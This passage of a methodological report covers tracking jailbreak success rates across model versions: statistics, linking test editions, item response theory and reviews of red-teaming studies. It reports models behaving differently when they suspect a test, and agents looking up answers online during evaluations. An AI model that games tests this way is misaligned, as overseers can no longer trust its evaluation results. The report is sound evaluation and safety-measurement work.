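Stopping a test too early can also overstate a rare success rate. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, Pilditch found that optstop without its safeguard stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, which treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is low, it continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. The simulation applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%, but the tool's default threshold is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would be above that default, so the safeguard might not start in time. A tester who expects low rates should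 raise the threshold.

The intervals can also miss the true value more often than they should. In another simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time. They never contained it when the true rate was exactly zero.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests trying the tool on finished tests, then running it alongside a full test without stopping anything, and only then letting it stop a test. The prompts must be in random order, or an easy batch at the start could end the test too soon. For a long series, I'd use optstop on the renewed set and always run the anchor set in full. If the tool skipped different anchor items in March and September, the tester would lose many of the pairs that make the comparison precise.

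### Whether the change matters

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change. With 100,000 independent prompts in each round, a rise from 4.0% to 4.3% would have a p-value below 0.001, though few companies would change a product because of it. A rise from 4% to 8% might be serious but would not be significant with only 100 prompts in each round. The tester should therefore decide beforehand what change would matter and compare it with the confidence interval.

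*ShallowDefend* (2026) reports intervals for all its safety results and recommends reading the intervals before the point estimates. Suppose the school decides that a rise of 2 points would justify action.

| 95% interval for the change | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| +2.4 to +5.6 points | The assistant is worse by enough to matter |
| +0.3 to +2.7 points | It is probably worse, but perhaps not by enough to matter |
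| −0.8 to +1.2 points | Any rise is probably too small to matter |
| −1.5 to +4.5 points | The test was too small to tell |

The paired comparison of 1,000 prompts gave the interval in the second row. The school could run more prompts before deciding, or act at once if the fix takes little time or money. People most often misread the last row, because "no significant change" sounds like good news even when the data are consistent with a rise of 4.5 points.

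A success rate is also the wrong measure for a single very serious jailbreak. If a jailbreak reliably extracts instructions for a weapon, the tester should confirm that it works again and report it, even if the overall rate hasn't changed.

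## Linking results when the test changes

All the comparisons in the previous section assume that both rounds used the same test. The tester eventually has to change the test, and a chart that simply joins the new scores to the old ones can then show a trend in the wrong direction.

A newer model can look easier to manipulate than its predecessor because the test got harder. Suppose 5% of the attacks in edition 1 of a test succeed against model Y, and 9% of the attacks in a harder edition 2 succeed against its successor, model Z. The published results make Z look almost twice as easy to manipulate. But when the tester runs Y on edition 2 as well, 12% of the attacks succeed, so Z is more resistant than Y to the same attacks.

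Running Y on both editions is called a bridge run. It gives a fair comparison of Y with Z and lets the tester estimate what Z would have scored on edition 1. The tester can then plot Z on the same chart as older models that were never run on edition 2.

### Converting a score

Subtracting a fixed number of points from every new score can produce negative scores. Y scored 7 points higher on edition 2, and subtracting 7 points would put Z at 2% but a model that scored 5% on edition 2 at −2%. Adjusting the odds of success, which are the share of attacks that succeed divided by the share that fail, avoids this problem.

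1. Y's odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526 on edition 1 and 0.12/0.88 = 0.1364 on edition 2, so the new edition multiplies them by 2.59.
2. Z's odds on edition 2 are 0.09/0.91 = 0.0989.
3. Dividing by 2.59 gives Z odds of 0.0382 on edition 1.
4. Converting back to a rate gives 0.0382/1.0382, or about 3.7%.

The corrected series reads 5%, then 3.7%. Statisticians usually do this with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by 2.59 is then the same as adding 0.95:

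log-odds on edition 1 = log-odds on edition 2 − 0.95

The 3.7% estimate combines three measurements, each with its own error. If each measurement used 500 independent prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 2.1% to 6.3%. With 5,000 prompts each, it would run from 3.1% to 4.4%. To decide whether Z is really better than Y, the tester should compare their edition 2 scores directly, because that involves only two measurements. Even then, the difference between 9% and 12% on 500 prompts each gives a p-value of about 0.12 in an unpaired test.

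Errors also build up from one edition to the next. After four links of this size, each based on one model and 500 prompts, the converted odds could be wrong by a factor of about 2.6 in either direction.

The other way to link two editions is through shared anchor items. If both editions contain the same 250, the tester can compare Y and Z on those. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that exam boards link exams through either common questions or common candidates, but can rarely get every candidate to answer every question. It is easy to get every language model to do so, so a tester can use both methods and check whether the results agree.

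### Testing the link with several models

The conversion assumes that the two editions differ by the same amount, on the log-odds scale, for every model. Testing that assumption requires more than one bridge model. The figures here are invented.

| Bridge model | Edition 1 | Edition 2 | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2% | 5% | 3 | 2.6 |
| Y | 5% | 12% | 7 | 2.6 |
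| W | 20% | 39% | 19 | 2.6 |
| X | 10% | 11% | 1 | 1.1 |

V, Y and W rise by very different numbers of points, but their odds rise by the same factor, as the assumption requires. X doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because its developer had already trained it against the newer attacks. If the tester had used X as the only bridge, Z's converted score would have been 8.2% instead of 3.7%, and Z would have looked worse than Y.

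Gaps like this occur in practice. If we treat the AIR-BENCH Live scores as rates, the rewritten prompts multiplied the odds of compliance by about 2.6 for Kimi K2 and 1.1 for Grok 4.3.

With more bridge models, the tester can fit a line, as Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, does for two pairs of capability tests:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error

Here g converts a score to the chosen scale, such as log-odds. If the slope β is 1, the new edition shifts every model's score on that scale by the same amount, α. If β is above 1, the new edition also spreads the scores further apart.

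Seven systems had results on both versions of METR's time-horizon test, which estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. On a logarithmic scale, the slope relating the two sets of results was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A simple shift would give a slope of 1, so it fits poorly. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 on the log-odds scale but 1.31 on plain percentages, so whether the same data pass this check can depend on the scale. The tester should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results.

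A slope near 1 from six models is weak evidence. Costa calculates that a bridge of this size can reliably detect only a slope that differs from 1 by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, unless the tester deliberately chose systems from across the whole range of scores. The method also treats the old scores as exact, which tends to make the slope look smaller than it is.

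Few testers can run 30 systems, so it is more practical to convert only scores close to those of the bridge models. If the true slope is 1.2 and the line passes through Y's two scores, Z's converted score would be 3.9% instead of 3.7%, which hardly matters. But a model that scored 60% on edition 2 would convert to 28% instead of 37%.

If the bridge models disagree, the tester should first compare them within each class of attack. The new edition may contain more attacks of a class that some models resist badly. In that case, separate links for each class may work. Otherwise, the tester can publish a range (3.7% to 8.2% for Z) or leave the scores unconverted.

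### Item response theory

Exam boards often compare pupils who sat different papers by using item response theory (IRT), which estimates the difficulty of each question separately. For a safety test, the common two-parameter version is:

P(safe reply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's resistance, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates resistant models from weak ones. If a is 1 and θ is 3, the model replies safely 88% of the time to an item of difficulty 1, and 50% of the time to an item of difficulty 3. In the simpler Rasch version, a is 1 for every item, so the log-odds of a safe reply are θ − b. The bridge-run calculation applies the same idea to whole tests, and is only approximate if the items vary a lot in difficulty.

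Evaluators of general AI ability already use IRT. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) combines it with choosing questions to suit each model, which makes scores less variable. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) uses it to add new datasets to an existing suite, keeping the difficulties of the old anchor questions fixed because estimating everything again would shift the old results. With data from more than 400 models, 100 anchor questions per dataset predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. An error of that size is acceptable for a mathematics test but too large for measuring a success rate of 4%. The method also needs many reference models. On one of the two suites, results were unstable with 25 models and became reliable at around 100.

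If only total scores are available, *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits one curve for each benchmark instead of one for each item.

Two papers from 2026 applied IRT to safety testing. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues) used it on six benchmarks. On one of them, 67 of 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time, and IRT still separated those models by which items they failed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) fitted it to eight benchmarks and 192 models. On several of the benchmarks, about ten items chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate its score.

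Attacks fit the theory less well than exam questions do. A pupil who can solve hard equations can nearly always solve easy ones, but a model may resist a sophisticated attack and give way to a crude one that its developer never thought of. In Jain and colleagues' contests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each resisted the kind of manipulation that beat the other, a pattern that a single θ per model cannot describe.

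The number of θ values a safety test needs depends on what the test covers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high θ on a harmful-request test may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that one factor was enough for 3,150 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. The two results are compatible, because the second test contained only harmful requests.

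Safe models also provide very little data. If no model fails an item, its difficulty cannot be estimated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore dropped such items, but an anchor set has to keep them. Random variation in replies is another problem. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one common factor accounted for only 24% of the variation with a single reply to each prompt, compared with 73% with ten replies.

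Many of the models are versions of one another, so they are not like a large group of unrelated pupils. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI data often departs from the conditions of human testing. Costa cites their simulations as evidence that small or clustered samples of models can make item response theory (IRT) results unstable. With an adaptive attacker, there is also no fixed item whose difficulty can be estimated.

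Raw success rates should therefore stay in the published results. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that IRT can give different ability estimates to two models with the same accuracy, which would puzzle anyone who saw only the estimates.

### When anchor items stop working

An anchor item can link two rounds only while its difficulty stays the same. The difficulty changes if a developer patches the one attack the item contains, if the item gets into training data, or if models learn to recognise it as a test. In each case, the score improves more than the model's resistance to real attackers does.

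Checking items one by one can sometimes show which ones no longer work as anchors. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checks whether translation changes the difficulty of exam questions. It uses the most stable questions to align two languages, then tests whether each remaining question has shifted by more than chance, allowing for the number of questions tested. A tester could compare results from March and September in the same way. If most anchor items barely move, but ten items built on one template go from succeeding half the time to never succeeding, somebody has probably patched that template. The check needs repeated attempts on each item, and it fails if the developer trained on the whole anchor set, because then no item stands out.

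Reworded items can reveal that case. The tester rewrites each anchor item, keeping the request and the class of attack, and runs both versions on the old and new models. With invented figures:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 20% | 5% |
| New wording | 18% | 14% |

The success rate has fallen by 15 points on the original items but by only 4 on the reworded ones. Most of the apparent improvement is probably limited to the exact messages in the anchor set. Evaluators also have to run the reworded items on the old model, because rewording can make an attack stronger or weaker.

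The tester can also check for exposure by randomly splitting the private anchor set in half, then using one half in every round and the other only once a year. A random split makes the halves about equally difficult at the start. If the success rate later falls much further on the half used in every round, exposure is the most likely cause.

Public items can also leak during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how CAISI searched its old transcripts and found agents looking up answers and walkthroughs online. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, agents solved tasks this way in at least 0.3% of logs. These were tests of ability, and the rate was low, but an agent with a browser could find a published attack set the same way.

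### Models that recognise a test

A model may work out that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test item. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and found that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception tests as evaluations.

Recognizing a test seems to make models more cautious. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when they remarked that they were being tested, whether they thought the test measured their abilities or their safety. This was only a correlation, and it varied between prompts. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes stronger evidence from experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested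 changed how it responded to harmful requests.

The effect is not consistent, though. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test, 24% of its hazardous-task episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% when it did not. Some of that gap may arise because obviously dangerous tasks are easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated evaluation, but still carried out the task.

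The danger in a long series is that later models will suspect a test more often than earlier ones. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time when a model doesn't suspect a test and 4% when it does. If a model suspects a test on 5% of the items in March, the measured success rate is 9.7%. If its successor suspects a test on half of them in September, the measured rate is 7%, although real attackers would succeed as often as before.

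*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

The tester should record how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested, and report success rates with and without the attempts where it does. A low count is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. *SayDo* found no such remarks in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely to judge. Training a model not to mention tests might also leave its ability to recognise them intact. Asking the model whether it is being tested doesn't help much, because the question itself suggests a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims can mislead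 unless they specify which kind of awareness the tester measured.

A better check is to rewrite some items to resemble ordinary use. For the recipe assistant, a request could be placed in the middle of a real cookery conversation from the logs, with personal details removed. If attacks on the new model succeed more often with the realistic items than with the originals, and the old model showed no such difference, the new model may be recognizing the original items as tests, which would hide a weakness.

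IRT can also help detect models that act more cautiously when tested, at least in crude cases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Checking for unusual patterns of passes and failures detected at least 80% of the runs in which models became cautious on only some items, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It detected only 35% of the runs in which they became cautious on everything. Comparing each model's θ with its earlier value caught 84% of those runs, but this works only if the model is supposed to be unchanged. In a comparison of two versions, a higher θ could equally mean that the new one is safer.

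### Running the bridge before the old model disappears

Developers withdraw old closed models from service. After that, nobody can run Y on edition 2, so Z's 9% can't be linked to Y's 5%. Stored replies from Y don't solve this, because they don't include answers to new attacks.

Some important series depend entirely on closed models. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, 26 had a METR time-horizon result, and all 26 were closed. A future edition of that test could not include any that their developers had stopped offering.

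The tester should therefore do a bridge run when a model's retirement date is announced. If both editions of the test are ready, the tester should run them in the same week. If edition 2 isn't ready, the tester can run the old model several times on each item in a large pool of candidates and build the new edition from that pool later. Whoever selects the items should not see the old model's results, because seeing them would make the comparison with its successor unfair.

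Stored open-weight models are a useful backup, and Costa recommends keeping a fixed panel of them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how such a panel can be used to extend a scale. Nine open-weight models answered every anchor item 40 times, and the team used their answers to set the items' difficulties. To add a new item, the team ran it on the same nine models and kept the old difficulties fixed.

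The scale was fairly stable. Leaving out any one of the nine models changed a typical item's difficulty by about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, although one item in 20 moved by more than 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the category. The scale was less reliable for models outside the panel's range. On harmful requests, the most resistant panel model had a resistance estimate (θ) of 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B, a new model, scored 4.91 on a short adaptive test and 3.60 on the full anchor set. The largest panel model has 72 billion parameters, so a leading closed model might well be out of range too. A panel of models without filters also can't be used to measure how much harder a new edition is for a product that has them.

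### Joining, separating and ending series

| Situation | What to publish |
|---|---|
| The tester removed a few faulty items | One series, with the earlier scores recalculated |
| Several bridge models, spread across the range, show about the same shift | One series, with the join marked and the raw scores beside the converted ones |
| There are only one or two bridge models, or they disagree | Two series side by side, with at least two rounds in which every system takes both editions |
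| The new edition measures something else, such as whole conversations instead of single messages | A new series with no conversion |
| Nearly every system passes, the items have leaked, or the old test no longer resembles the product's use | A final round of the old series, with bridge runs, and then an end date |

Running both editions of the test in overlapping rounds costs more, but it often settles whether their results can be joined. If both editions show the same rise or fall twice in a row, the tester can join them with more confidence. If they move in opposite directions, the tester learns of a disagreement that a single joined line would have hidden.

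The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark shows why results can't be joined just because the tests share a name. Maple and colleagues explain that version 0.5 introduced the resilience gap, while version 0.7 developed a new way of classifying and selecting attacks and was never a benchmark release. They acknowledge that before version 1.0, choices outside the attacks could still affect the results, which made it hard to separate changes in the systems from changes in the evaluation. Scores from versions 0.5 and 1.0 therefore belong in separate series unless the same systems were tested on both.

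Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard ranked models by how many of their replies to 1,000 single-message prompts were seriously harmful. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote the prompts, mostly from scratch and without aiming at any particular model. Scale AI now labels the leaderboard "Deprecated (as of January 2025)". With a clear end date, readers are less likely to treat an old ranking as current, but they can't tell from the label whether the prompts had leaked, become too easy or stopped resembling real attacks.

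Testers can't continue the older test's series with scores from Fortress, Scale AI's later set of attacks. Fortress covers weapons, political violence and crime, while the older test also covered hate speech and self-harm, so even if a model took both tests, its two scores would measure different things. A tester who ends a series should state the reason, keep the final scores available, and list the models that also took the replacement test.

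## What repeated tests of model families have found

Several research teams have run the same test on successive versions of a model, and they did not find that the models became steadily harder to manipulate. In each study, however, something besides the model's safety training also changed. If every new model were harder to manipulate than the one before, a company could install the latest release and test less often.

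### Early series on GPT, Llama and Qwen

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, ran 17 published jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 forbidden questions in 16 categories. The paper was later renamed *JailbreakRadar*. In an early attempt at tracking, the team also retested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks.

Testing every two weeks can catch a sudden change soon after it happens, but 160 questions are too few to detect a small change. Even if every round used all 160, the success rate of a method that works about half the time would have to rise or fall by roughly 11 percentage points between rounds to be distinguishable from chance variation in an unpaired comparison.

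The main results compare two versions of Meta's Llama, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, at the same size. The most successful method reached 88% on Llama 3 and 55% on Llama 3.1, which suggests a real improvement against the worst attack. However, one of the 17 methods got 50 replies to each question while the others got one, so a model's highest rate may partly reflect extra tries.

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) examines whether new versions of models are more robust. The extended journal version (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten versions of OpenAI's GPT models and successive versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It used the same questions, three automated attack methods and judge (GPT-4) throughout, but the attack programs could adapt to each version's replies.

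The jailbreak results went in both directions:

- **GPT-3.5:** The November 2023 version resisted best, and the January 2024 version was weaker.
- **GPT-4:** The January 2024 version resisted all three methods best. The April 2024 version was the worst of the four against one of them.
- **GPT-4o:** The newest version, from November 2024, resisted best.
- **Qwen:** Newer versions of the smallest model resisted better. At the middle size, the newest version did worse under attack than its predecessors.

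The Llama results are harder to interpret because the team included base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The base models also scored close to 100% for refusing plain requests. A base model may ramble instead of answering, and a judge could easily count that as a refusal.

GPT-4o and the smallest Qwen model did improve at resisting jailbreaks, so Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that upgraded models were no more robust than their predecessors in any of the families. Their conclusion also covers misclassifying altered text and choosing a false answer over a true one. A single robustness score would hide a trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and classifying text accurately. The GPT-3.5 version that resisted jailbreaks best was the worst at classification. When the team trained a Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples, it resisted jailbreaks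 better but became less accurate on three of five classification tasks.

The team also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from late January 2024. GPT-3.5's scores shifted in mid-February, when OpenAI pointed the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" to a newer version. The weekly tests covered only classification, so they didn't measure how the model's resistance to jailbreaks changed from week to week.

### Four generations of Gemma

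Mitra published a study of Google's Gemma models in June 2026 and revised it in November. In each run, a search program tried about 10,000 attacks on one model and saved the best one for each combination of attack type, text format and harm category. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these saved attacks that produced a harmful reply. An ASR of 33.7% means that about a third of the saved attacks worked, so it isn't comparable with a success rate calculated over all attempts.

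The search program, the pool of requests and the judge were the same for all four generations. The models differed in more than their safety training, because each generation was larger than the last and Gemma 3 introduced image input.

| | Gemma 1 (7B, 2024) | Gemma 2 (9B, 2024) | Gemma 3 (12B, 2025) | Gemma 4 (31B, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, average of three runs | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
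| Saved attacks that the model did not refuse | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| ASR for 400 plain requests, without the search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| ASR for cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| ASR for misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| ASR for copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| ASR for chemical and biological harm | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to manipulate and Gemma 4 the hardest. Three runs per model are too few for the search results to reach statistical significance, but the plain requests provide separate evidence. A rough unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and below 0.001 for the fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. The test treats the 400 requests as independent and relies on the same judge.

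A static benchmark can reveal this rise and fall if somebody runs it on every generation. The plain requests came from HarmBench, a static benchmark, and they show the same peak, contrary to Mitra's argument that such benchmarks would miss the change entirely.

The overall rates don't show the large differences between categories. Cybercrime successes almost disappeared with Gemma 4, but its misinformation rate was seven times Gemma 1's. Some category averages are also unstable. Gemma 4's copyright rates in three runs were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%, so its 25% average comes almost entirely from one run.

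Mitra then replayed each model's saved attacks on the other three generations, and only 1.4% to 7.9% of them produced harmful replies. Most attacks seem to have worked only on the model for which the program developed them. Fixes by Google can't fully explain this, because attacks developed on newer models also did badly on older ones.

The search reached a success rate of 19.0% on Gemma 2, and a new search on Gemma 3 reached 33.7%. Replayed attacks succeeded only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, so a tester who relied on them would have mistakenly seen a large improvement over Gemma 2.

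### What the Gemma revision changed

The revision replaced the count of non-refusals with a count of harmful replies. The four generations rank in the same order on both measures, so the main finding still holds.

The finding about replayed attacks changed much more. The first version reported that 44% to 46% of attacks from other generations worked on Gemma 3, and 49% to 52% on Gemma 1, but most of the replies counted as successes were not harmful. Judging success only by whether the model refused had exaggerated the success rate by a factor of two to three for attacks on their original model and by 6 to 16 for replayed ones, so no single correction factor would fix both sets of figures.

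The p-values behind the withdrawn claim of significance, 0.030 and 0.032, came from a programming error.

Some doubt remains about the judge's ratings because this small model also guided the search and may have steered it towards replies that it wrongly rated harmful. Mitra gave 52 high-scoring replies to a larger model from the same family. The larger model agreed with 34 (74%) of the first judge's 46 harmful ratings, including 18 of 21 for cybercrime, 6 of 9 for misinformation and 5 of 10 for copyright.

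Overall, the two judges agreed only weakly on harm, with a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is often low when nearly all items belong to one class, as they did here. The larger problem is that this sample can reveal false alarms but few misses, and no person checked the labels.

Correcting for the false alarms probably wouldn't change the order of the generations. Reducing each category's rate by the share that the second judge rejected gives roughly 17%, 14%, 25% and 7% for the four generations. This correction is based on very small samples, but Gemma 3 would still have the highest rate unless the errors differed a lot between models.

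The cause of the peak is less certain. Mitra suspects that adding image input disrupted the safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the hardest to manipulate. Changes in the training data or method could explain the peak equally well. A more capable model may also give the search program more useful replies.

### Eight multimodal models in two phases

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, February 2026) tested four models, and then four later models from the same developers, on the same 726 prompts. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote the prompts, which covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and the other half were versions of the same prompts with an image. Human raters scored every reply from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written it.

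The published success rates closely match the share of ratings above 1 for seven of the eight models. A success therefore seems to include "mildly harmful" replies, which the scale defines as having only minor, negligible impact. The last two columns apply a stricter threshold to the published counts of ratings.

| Change of model | Any harm, before | Any harm, after | At least moderate harm, before | At least moderate harm, after |
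|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% | 19% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | 30.9% | 26.9% |

Ford and colleagues report that GPT and Claude became easier to manipulate, while Pixtral and Qwen became slightly harder to manipulate. Under a stricter threshold, GPT also became harder to manipulate, and Claude's increase in vulnerability was 2.5 points rather than 10. The share of "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% for GPT-4o to 1.4% for GPT-5.

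A change in how the models refuse probably explains part of this. Raters marked GPT-4o's reply as a standard refusal, such as a bare statement that it can't help, in 63% of ratings, but GPT-5's in only 0.4%. A bare refusal contains almost nothing that a rater could call harmful, while a longer reply that discusses the subject safely gives raters more to object to, even if it wouldn't help anyone do harm.

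The two phases apparently used entirely different raters, since the first had 17, the second had 12, and the statistical analysis includes 29 people. A stricter second panel would make every newer model look worse. That can't fully explain the results, because the share of mildly harmful ratings fell slightly for Qwen while it more than tripled for GPT. But the change of raters makes the comparison between phases less certain. The study's standard errors for comparing GPT-4o with the second-phase models are about four times those for comparing it with the other first-phase models.

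Whether the success rate rose or fell also depended on the type of prompt. For GPT, it rose from 9% to 27% with images but fell from 30% to 26% with text alone. For Qwen, it fell from 47% to 35% with images but rose from 31% to 33% with text alone. A text-only test would therefore have shown the opposite trend from the full results for two of the four families.

Ford and colleagues' counts don't support their explanation that Claude scored low because it often refused. Standard refusals made up 13% of the ratings for Sonnet 3.5 and about 1% for Sonnet 4.5, far less than for GPT-4o or either Qwen model. Most of the Claude replies that raters considered harmless engaged with the prompt in some way.

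### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known evidence of improvement comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert red-teamer took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

The expert broke the first system with a publicly known attack but had to develop a new one for the second. If nobody had published the first attack, finding it might have taken hours too. The comparison suggests that the second system was better protected against people who copy attacks from the internet. It provides less evidence about how the systems would compare against someone who develops new attacks.

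One search per system also leaves a lot to chance. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break, and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of searching. The chance that the second search would take at least r times as long as the first is then:

P = 1 / (1 + r)

Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes, so the probability is 1/43, or about 2%. That is some evidence of a real difference, but its size is almost unknown. On the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,600. The 2% would be too low if AISI chose this pair for its striking contrast, because AISI has studied more than 30 systems and some pairs will differ greatly by chance.

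If the same team tested both systems, its extra experience should have shortened the second search, so learning is unlikely to explain the increase. But learning could distort the next comparison, because the team now has a new jailbreak. A variant of it might break a third system in an hour even if that system's safeguards are no weaker. To separate the effect of learning from changes in the safeguards, AISI could have several experts of similar experience test both systems, with half starting on each, and give them all the same collection of known attacks.

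AISI's later tests of GPT-5.6 can't extend the comparison, because those testers were looking for cyber jailbreaks and could see the filters' decisions.

AISI also found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, while experts needed many hours to jailbreak others. On the same system, jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse. AISI acknowledges that progress can look rapid or very limited depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are compared.

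More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI compared scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the success rates of attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The true relation could be stronger if the comparison included few models; with 20, for example, the 95% interval would allow an R² as high as 0.44. AISI attributes robustness mainly to how much work the developer puts into safeguards, which would also explain why two equally new systems can differ so much.

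### Whether models improve steadily

The direction of change varies even within a single family.

| Change of model | Harder to manipulate? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Yes, against the most successful attack | One method had many more tries |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 to January 2024 | No | Only three attack methods |
| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 | Yes | Only three attack methods |
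| Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 | No | One small judge |
| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | Yes, but copyright successes may have risen | One small judge |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Depends on the threshold for harm | Different raters |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | Probably not | Different raters |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | Probably, mainly against prompts with images | Different raters |

The more recent results described earlier are also mixed. Attacks succeeded more often on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, but less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8. *PandaGuard* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, found that newer models are not consistently safer.

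One well-supported reversal is enough to disprove the claim that every release is safer than the last. The rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is the best candidate because it appears in all three runs of the search, in the count of refusals and in the plain requests. The Claude and GPT-5 results are weaker evidence because the raters changed.

These studies can't show whether models are getting harder to manipulate on average. That would require testing a representative sample of model families with the same attackers and judges throughout, but these researchers chose a few well-known families. Models could easily be improving slowly on average despite all the reversals in the table.

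Products may also have improved more than the models inside them. The Gemma tests did not include the outside filters that a product might have, and AISI links the progress on biological misuse partly to extra monitoring. Buyers therefore need results for the complete product, separated by kind of harm, and the previous version's results on the same test.

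## Acting on a worse result and publishing the record

A developer that finds a new version of its model easier to manipulate than the last has to decide whether to release it. It should set the rule for that decision before running the test, because a company that has already announced a launch date can find a reason to accept almost any score.

### Thresholds for action

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies included conditions for halting their development plans. A tester needs a more specific plan that sets a limit and a first response for each kind of harm. The table gives an invented example for the recipe assistant, which now also answers food-safety questions and handles bookings.

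| Kind of harm | Absolute limit | Limit on getting worse | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing the secret recipe | Top of the 95% interval below 8% | A rise of at most 2 points | Keep the old version in service |
| Dangerous advice on preserving food | Top of the 95% interval below 1% | None needed | Send these questions to a person |
| Revealing a customer's details | No attack that works twice | None needed | Cut off access to the bookings |

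With 500 attacks, the 1% limit doesn't allow a single success, because one success would put the top of the interval at 1.1%.

With only an absolute limit, the success rate for the recipe could slowly rise from 1% to 5% without anyone having to act. A rule against getting worse would catch that rise, but it compares each version only with the previous one, so a system that improved from 30% to 29% would pass. Small increases can also add up over several releases without any one of them breaking the rule.

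The school therefore applies both limits and measures any rise against one named reference version instead of the latest release. The reference shouldn't be whichever version scored best, since the best score in a long series is probably partly luck.

Chance also affects the 2-point rule. If each version faces 500 independent attacks and the true rate stays at 4%, the rule will hold back an unchanged system about 5% of the time. It will catch a rise to 8% about nine times in ten, but a rise to 6% only about half the time.

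### From the alarm to the cause

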